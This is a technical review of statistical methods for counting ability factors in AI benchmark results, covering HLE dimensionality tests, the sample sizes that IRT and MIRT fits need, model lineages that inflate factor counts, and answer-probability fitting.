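Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject domains, such as mathematics and chemistry. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether the domain scores measure distinct abilities. They started with the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no image. They dropped AI models with many missing answers, then 85 questions that every remaining model failed, which left 29 models and 428 questions.

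The obvious method is a confirmatory fit with one factor per domain, which uses the correlations between items. The 428 items form 91,378 pairs, but the table has only 12,412 responses, 29 per item. Subtracting an item's average leaves 28 values that can vary freely, so an ordinary correlation matrix for these items has rank 28 at most. At least 400 of its 428 eigenvalues are therefore zero, and it has no inverse.

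Sharma and colleagues used tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the hidden continuous qualities behind two pass/fail results are related. Software estimates these one pair at a time, so the estimates can contradict one another. If item A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, but a separate estimate for B and C can fall below that. The average item had only about five passes among the 29 models, so a single pass can change an estimate a lot. The resulting matrix was rank-deficient and not positive definite, so some combinations of items had a variance of zero or less. Sharma and colleagues ruled out confirmatory factor analysis because its fit indices would have been invalid.

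Instead, they fitted a 2PL with one ability and calculated four statistics that don't require inverting the matrix. To find out what values to expect from 29 models, they simulated thousands of tables of the same size. Some tables had a single ability, and others had two or three abilities, each covering a group of domains, with a chosen correlation between them. The last two columns below show how often each statistic detected the separate abilities, as a range across the two-ability and three-ability versions.

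| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | Detected, abilities correlated at 0.8 | Detected, abilities correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the main components of item responses explained by domain | 0.035 | 0.031 | 79% | 100% |
| Extra correlation within domains after removing general ability (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% | 84–97% |
| Lowest correlation between a domain ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% | 74–85% |
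| Median rank correlation between accuracies in two domains | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% | 80–97% |

The first three results are what a single ability would produce. The third, a correlation of 0.81 between a domain and the whole test, is not evidence of a separate skill, because the simulation shows that with 29 models, estimation error alone lowers the correlation that far. The study also could not rule out separate abilities that are closely correlated. When the simulated abilities correlated at 0.9, even the most sensitive statistic detected them only about a third of the time.

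The fourth statistic, the median rank correlation, supports a different conclusion from the others. Only 0.6% of the single-ability tables had a value as low as 0.43. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general factor dominates but that rankings shift somewhat between domains. Abilities that follow the domain labels do not easily explain this shift, because a value of 0.43 is typical of abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, and the first statistic would almost certainly have detected those.

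The simulated abilities may be part of the explanation. They came from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real estimates, but the real models are bunched together, with 80% of them between −1.14 and −0.26 and a few far outside that range. The normal distribution would put the middle models further apart than they really are, so their simulated rankings would agree too well across domains. Drawing the simulated abilities from the 29 real estimates would test this.

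All four statistics depend on the domain labels, so they would miss a factor that spans domains, such as skill at eliminating wrong options. The simulation also treated the 29 models as unrelated. The researchers started with 37 models, 12 of them from OpenAI, including three sizes of GPT-4.1. If related models give similar answers, the real table contains less information than a simulated one of the same size.

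### How many AI models a fit needs

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, variational inference and a neural estimator across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The more scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that the fits in that study recovered item parameters poorly with 30 test-takers.

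The simulation doesn't directly test the number of factors. The abstract lists rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics as the outcomes, and it doesn't say whether any of the "three common IRT models" had several abilities. Still, a three-factor model estimates four parameters per item and a 2PL estimates two, so a sample too small for the 2PL is very unlikely to be enough for MIRT.

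Jiang and colleagues also point out that abilities in AI data can be clustered, which makes factors particularly hard to count. Suppose the models form two tight clusters, one older and one newer. Each item then has two pass rates, one per cluster, and the table is little more informative than one with two rows. Two points define a single direction, so an analyst would find one factor even if the newer models had improved at five unrelated skills.

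Bulut follows their advice to simulate tables from the fitted model and check whether the same procedure recovers the known values. For MIRT, this would mean simulating tables from the fitted loadings, with the real number of AI models and a realistic distribution of abilities, and counting how often the procedure finds the right number of factors. The Humanity's Last Exam study did something similar for its four statistics.

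### Model lineages

A model lineage is a group of AI models that share a base model, training data or developer. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, merging the weights of several, or quantizing one (storing its weights less precisely). The new model inherits much of the original's knowledge, including its mistakes. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants of a few base architectures. They call this pseudo-replication and say it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the factor structure towards the largest families.

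Smaller tables have the same problem. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, four developers made 88 of the 192 AI models, and Alibaba alone made 36. A developer's name doesn't fully identify a model's lineage, since the list includes versions of Meta's Llama models from Nous Research and NVIDIA.

Some rows may even be the same model under two names. Rivera and colleagues queried 16 of their models again and found two catalogue entries whose answers differed on 8.0–9.4% of items. Each entry's own answers differed slightly more between runs, on 10.0–10.2% of items, so both names probably refer to the same weights.

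The two most similar models among the 134 in the factor analysis differ on 284 items across all eight benchmarks. A typical model's answers differed from its own earlier answers on 25% of TruthfulQA items and 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items, or about 225 items on those two benchmarks alone. By this rough comparison, the two most similar models may be no more different than two runs of one model.

Closely related models can create a factor even when there are no abilities to find. Suppose 100 AI models answer 3,000 unrelated items, and each model has a 50% chance of passing each item. Now suppose that a share f of the models are exact copies of one base model. Two items will correlate at f/(1 + f) if the base model passes both or fails both, and at −f/(1 + f) if it passes only one.

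| Models with identical answers, out of 100 | Size of the correlation between items | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 42 |
| 2 | 0.02 | about 60 |
| 10 | 0.09 | about 270 |
| 40 | 0.29 | about 860 |

A single pair of identical rows is enough to make parallel analysis report a factor, because 3,000 items share the tiny correlations that the pair creates. Such a pair would go unnoticed in a human test with 5,000 people and 40 items. Items that the base model passes load on the factor in one direction, items that it fails load in the other, and the copies all sit at the same end. If the base model happened to pass many chemistry items, an analyst might name the factor "chemistry".

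Real fine-tunes change some of the answers, so their effect is weaker. But some of the 22 components that Rivera and colleagues found in their permutation test could come from pairs of similar models, because the shuffling destroys resemblances between models as well as correlations between items.

Some model families have their own response patterns in real data. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a separate 2PL to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. For high school government and politics, they plotted each AI model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the correct answer. The points formed several curved bands, and the upper one consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral. These models had higher estimated abilities than others with the same average, so they must have done relatively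 better on the items that separate strong models from weak ones.

Models in the same family can also agree with the same wrong reference answers in a benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items with such answers. One reward model (a model that scores other models' outputs) agreed with the wrong answers on 78% of these items, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. If a results table contained twenty fine-tunes of such a model, the mislabelled items could form a separate factor.

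A factor that follows ancestry can still be a real capability. If one base model was trained on much more code than the others, its descendants may all be better at programming. But forty descendants then provide evidence from only one training run. We can't tell whether scores on a group of items improved together because the items depend on one skill or because that run happened to cover them all.

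### How shared ancestry changes the BIC result

The published fits to the safety benchmarks allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Recall that BIC selected two factors when it counted the 134 AI models as its observations. If those models carry only as much information as m independent ones, we can scale the log-likelihood down to match:

BIC = k ln m − 2 (m/134) ln L

We calculated the values in the table by applying this formula to the published log-likelihoods. The calculation is approximate and ignores the priors on the loadings. Each entry is the fit's BIC minus the lowest BIC in its row, so the selected fit has a value of 0.

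| Independent models (m) | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0 | 3,300 | 13,200 | 27,100 |
| 134 (as published) | 11,200 | 0 | 2,200 | 12,100 |
| 268 | 62,000 | 18,300 | 1,300 | 0 |

With 67 independent models, BIC selects one factor. It selects two starting at about 83 independent models, three at about 150, and four at about 253. The last row shows the result of adding one exact copy of every AI model and treating the copies as new respondents. BIC would then select four factors, the most that Rivera and colleagues fitted, although the copies contain no new information.

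The figure of 67 is an illustration, but it isn't extreme. For estimating an average, N models in families of size g, whose members correlate at r, are worth about

N / (1 + (g − 1) r)

independent models. For 134 models in families of four with r = 1/3, this gives 67. We don't know the right value for these data, partly because r should measure only the similarity that remains after the factors are taken into account.

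If BIC selected one factor at m = 67, this would mean that the evidence for a second ability was too weak to justify about 5,000 more loadings, not that AI models differ in only one safety-related ability. The two-stage analysis, which needs far fewer parameters, would still support at least two abilities.

Sparse priors don't prevent closely related models from inflating the number of factors. Copying every row doubles the log-likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged, so at the same spike rate, PXL-EM would set fewer loadings to zero and might keep a column it would otherwise remove. Chen and Li's criterion has a similar weakness, because copying the rows doubles the log-likelihood gain from each factor, while the criterion's penalty rises only with the logarithm of the number of models.

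Held-out likelihood is safer only if the held-out models are not closely related to the training models. Rivera and colleagues split their 134 models into five groups, apparently without regard to lineage. If a held-out model has one near-twin in the table, the twin has about an 80% chance of being in the training data. When it is, a factor that describes only the quirks the two models share would improve the prediction and look like a general capability.

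### Removing relatives or modelling them

The simplest remedy is to remove near-duplicate AI models before fitting. Land and Bikel chose their 114 AI models so that no two had pass/fail results correlated at 0.8 or more, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Their statistical model includes only one ability dimension, so their results don't show how this correlation limit would affect the number of factors.

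A limit on raw correlations can also remove the wrong models. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each have a 95% chance of passing an easy item and a 5% chance of passing a hard one. Their results would correlate at 0.81, so the limit would exclude one of them, but twenty fine-tunes whose results correlate at 0.75 could all stay. It would make more sense to compare the models after accounting for item difficulty and the main factors. Repeated runs of the same model, like those of Rivera and colleagues, would show how much disagreement to expect from a true duplicate.

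The alternative is to keep the relatives and include the relationship in the statistical model. Bulut did this for 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Many runs share an AI model or a scaffold, so the ability of each run is a sum:

θ_run = μ_model + γ_scaffold + δ_run

All three parts are random effects, drawn from normal distributions whose variances are estimated in the fit. Two runs with the same AI model have the same μ, so their abilities are correlated in the fit. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate their effects, the AI model accounts for 81% of the variance in ability, with an uncertainty interval from 54% to 93%. The abilities of two runs that share a model but not a scaffold would therefore correlate at about 0.81.

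The same idea could work for lineages in MIRT, with each ability split into a part shared by the whole lineage and a part specific to the AI model. But this requires data that can separate lineage from other differences. In Bulut's full table, 93 of the 111 AI models appear with only one scaffold, so for those runs the split between μ and γ depends mostly on the prior. Similarly, if every model with extensive code training came from the same base model, no fit could separate coding skill from ancestry.

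Bulut's statistical model has only one ability. Among the MIRT studies, Hardy and colleagues come closest to this remedy. Their variance decomposition and their regression on the bifactor abilities both control for the contributor of each entry. However, they chose the bifactor structure in an earlier step that resampled items rather than AI models. The contributor is also an imperfect substitute for lineage, since two people can fine-tune the same base model.

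### Testing the factors on other lineages

A more direct test is to leave out a whole lineage. The analyst fits one, two and three factors to every AI model except, say, those derived from Qwen, then calculates how probable the Qwen models' responses are under each fit. The analyst repeats this for each lineage and keeps only the factors that improve prediction for the omitted lineages.

The MIRT studies of AI models covered so far divided their data differently. Rivera and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues held out random groups of models, while Stewart and colleagues held out single responses. Bulut's work, which models one ability, is again a partial precedent. He also held out runs at random, but sorted them by whether the training data included the same AI model, the same scaffold, both or neither. MIRT researchers could similarly report their existing results separately for held-out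 models with and without close relatives in the training data, without refitting anything.

Leaving out a lineage can make a real factor fail the test. If only one family has been trained for a skill, leaving that family out removes all the evidence for the skill. We should then say that the factor depends on one family, which doesn't make it an artefact.

Resampling by lineage measures how much the factor count varies. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual AI models at random with replacement and repeats the whole analysis on each new table, whereas resampling by lineage draws whole families. Takayama and Shimizu use a related calculation for the standard errors of their item estimates. It allows for dependence among one AI model's responses but treats different models as independent, and they warn that related models can violate this assumption. A natural extension would be to treat each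 lineage as one unit.

When drawing with replacement selects a family twice, though, the table contains exact copies of its models, which can produce extra factors if the table is wide, as in the example above. Drawing half of the lineages without replacement would avoid this, but each fit would include fewer models.

The main limitation of either test is the small number of lineages. The 192 AI models in the safety study come from 36 developers, many of which contributed only one or two models. The largest families have much more influence, so the result can depend heavily on whether a particular half of the models includes Qwen.

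### Matching factors between fits

Two resamples can both have three factors that measure different things. To compare them, the analyst needs to match the columns of their loading matrices, usually with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ_j x_j y_j / √(Σ_j x_j² × Σ_j y_j²)

Here x_j and y_j are the loadings of item j on the two factors. The coefficient is 1 if the columns are proportional and 0 if they have no overlap. For loadings of (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0) and (0.7, 0.8, 0, 0.1), it is 1.12/1.14, or 0.98. Researchers commonly treat two factors as equivalent if the coefficient is 0.95 or above. The sign of a factor is arbitrary, so −0.98 is as good a match as 0.98.

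The congruence coefficient is less informative for a general factor, because it doesn't subtract the average loading. Two unrelated columns of random loadings between 0.2 and 0.8 would have a congruence of about 0.89. The coefficient is more informative for sparse columns, because two factors that load on different items have a congruence near zero.

For an exploratory fit, the analyst must also rotate the two solutions to comparable axes before comparing them. If we rotate one solution to match the other as closely as possible, some of the agreement comes from the rotation. An estimator such as PXL-EM determines its axes separately in each resample, so high congruence would be better evidence that the axes are stable.

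Rivera and colleagues report a congruence of 1.000 between the loadings from their own MIRT software and those from an independent package on simulated data with two factors. This shows that the software works, but not that another set of AI models would give the same factors. Huang and Gu's three factors were stable across random splits of the data, which is closer to testing this. But when 5,055 leaderboard entries are split at random, both halves will contain many fine-tunes of the same base models. Splitting by lineage and then calculating congruence would show whether different model families give the same factors.

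### Answer probabilities in place of passes and failures

Another approach is to get more information from each AI model. On a multiple-choice item, some models report the probability they give to each option. A model that gives 90% to the correct answer and one that gives 40% may both pass, but the probabilities show a difference. Takayama and Shimizu fit the 2PL to these probabilities by maximising, for each item,

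q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where q is the probability the AI model gave to the correct answer and p is the probability that the 2PL predicts. If q is 0 or 1, this is the usual log-likelihood for a failure or a pass, so both kinds of data can go into the same fit.

In their simulations, probabilities gave more precise item estimates than pass/fail results. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with pass/fail results reduced the error slightly more than adding 100 more models with pass/fail results. But when they added models with pass/fail results to a table of probabilities, the item estimates at first became worse, because the method gives the noisier pass/fail responses equal weight.

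This could help count factors, because random passes and failures weaken the correlations between items. Suppose AI models' true chances of passing have a standard deviation of 0.25 around an average of 0.5, and are identical for two items. The pass/fail results would correlate at only 0.25. With the noise that Takayama and Shimizu assumed for probabilities, the correlation would be about 0.87. With 48 models, the correlation between unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.15 in both cases, so the larger correlation would be much easier to detect.

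The real gains from using probabilities instead of passes and failures may be smaller. Takayama and Shimizu based their noise level on how much reported probabilities vary when someone repeats the same question. But an AI model may have learned one fact and missed another of equal difficulty. It would then give the right answer 99% on one item and 1% on the other every time, and its probabilities would add little information to its passes and failures.

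Their real data combined probabilities for 6,487 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard with pass/fail results for 79 models in HELM. For the 22 models with both, with item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.13 using probabilities and 0.50 using pass/fail results. However, the two sources used different prompts, and ability estimates for the same models tended to be higher with the HELM data. In a MIRT fit, such a difference between sources could look like another factor.

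Many current models don't provide these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability for its final choice. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* instead used up to 32 attempts per item and replaced each pass or failure with a success rate. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses Beta-IRT, a version of IRT that accepts either probabilities or success rates.

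Takayama and Shimizu fit one ability per subject and leave the multidimensional version to future work. The study with repeated attempts fit two and three factors, as described earlier, but most of those fits failed the check for agreement between runs. It had only 12 AI models for its non-agentic benchmarks, so the correlation between two unrelated items would have a standard error of about 0.3 no matter how many times each model attempted them.

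More precise responses also don't make related models independent. If a fine-tune has inherited its base model's probabilities, measuring them more precisely makes it easier to detect a factor that reflects shared ancestry, along with the real capability factors. Probabilities are therefore most useful when an analyst has a few dozen AI models from many lineages.
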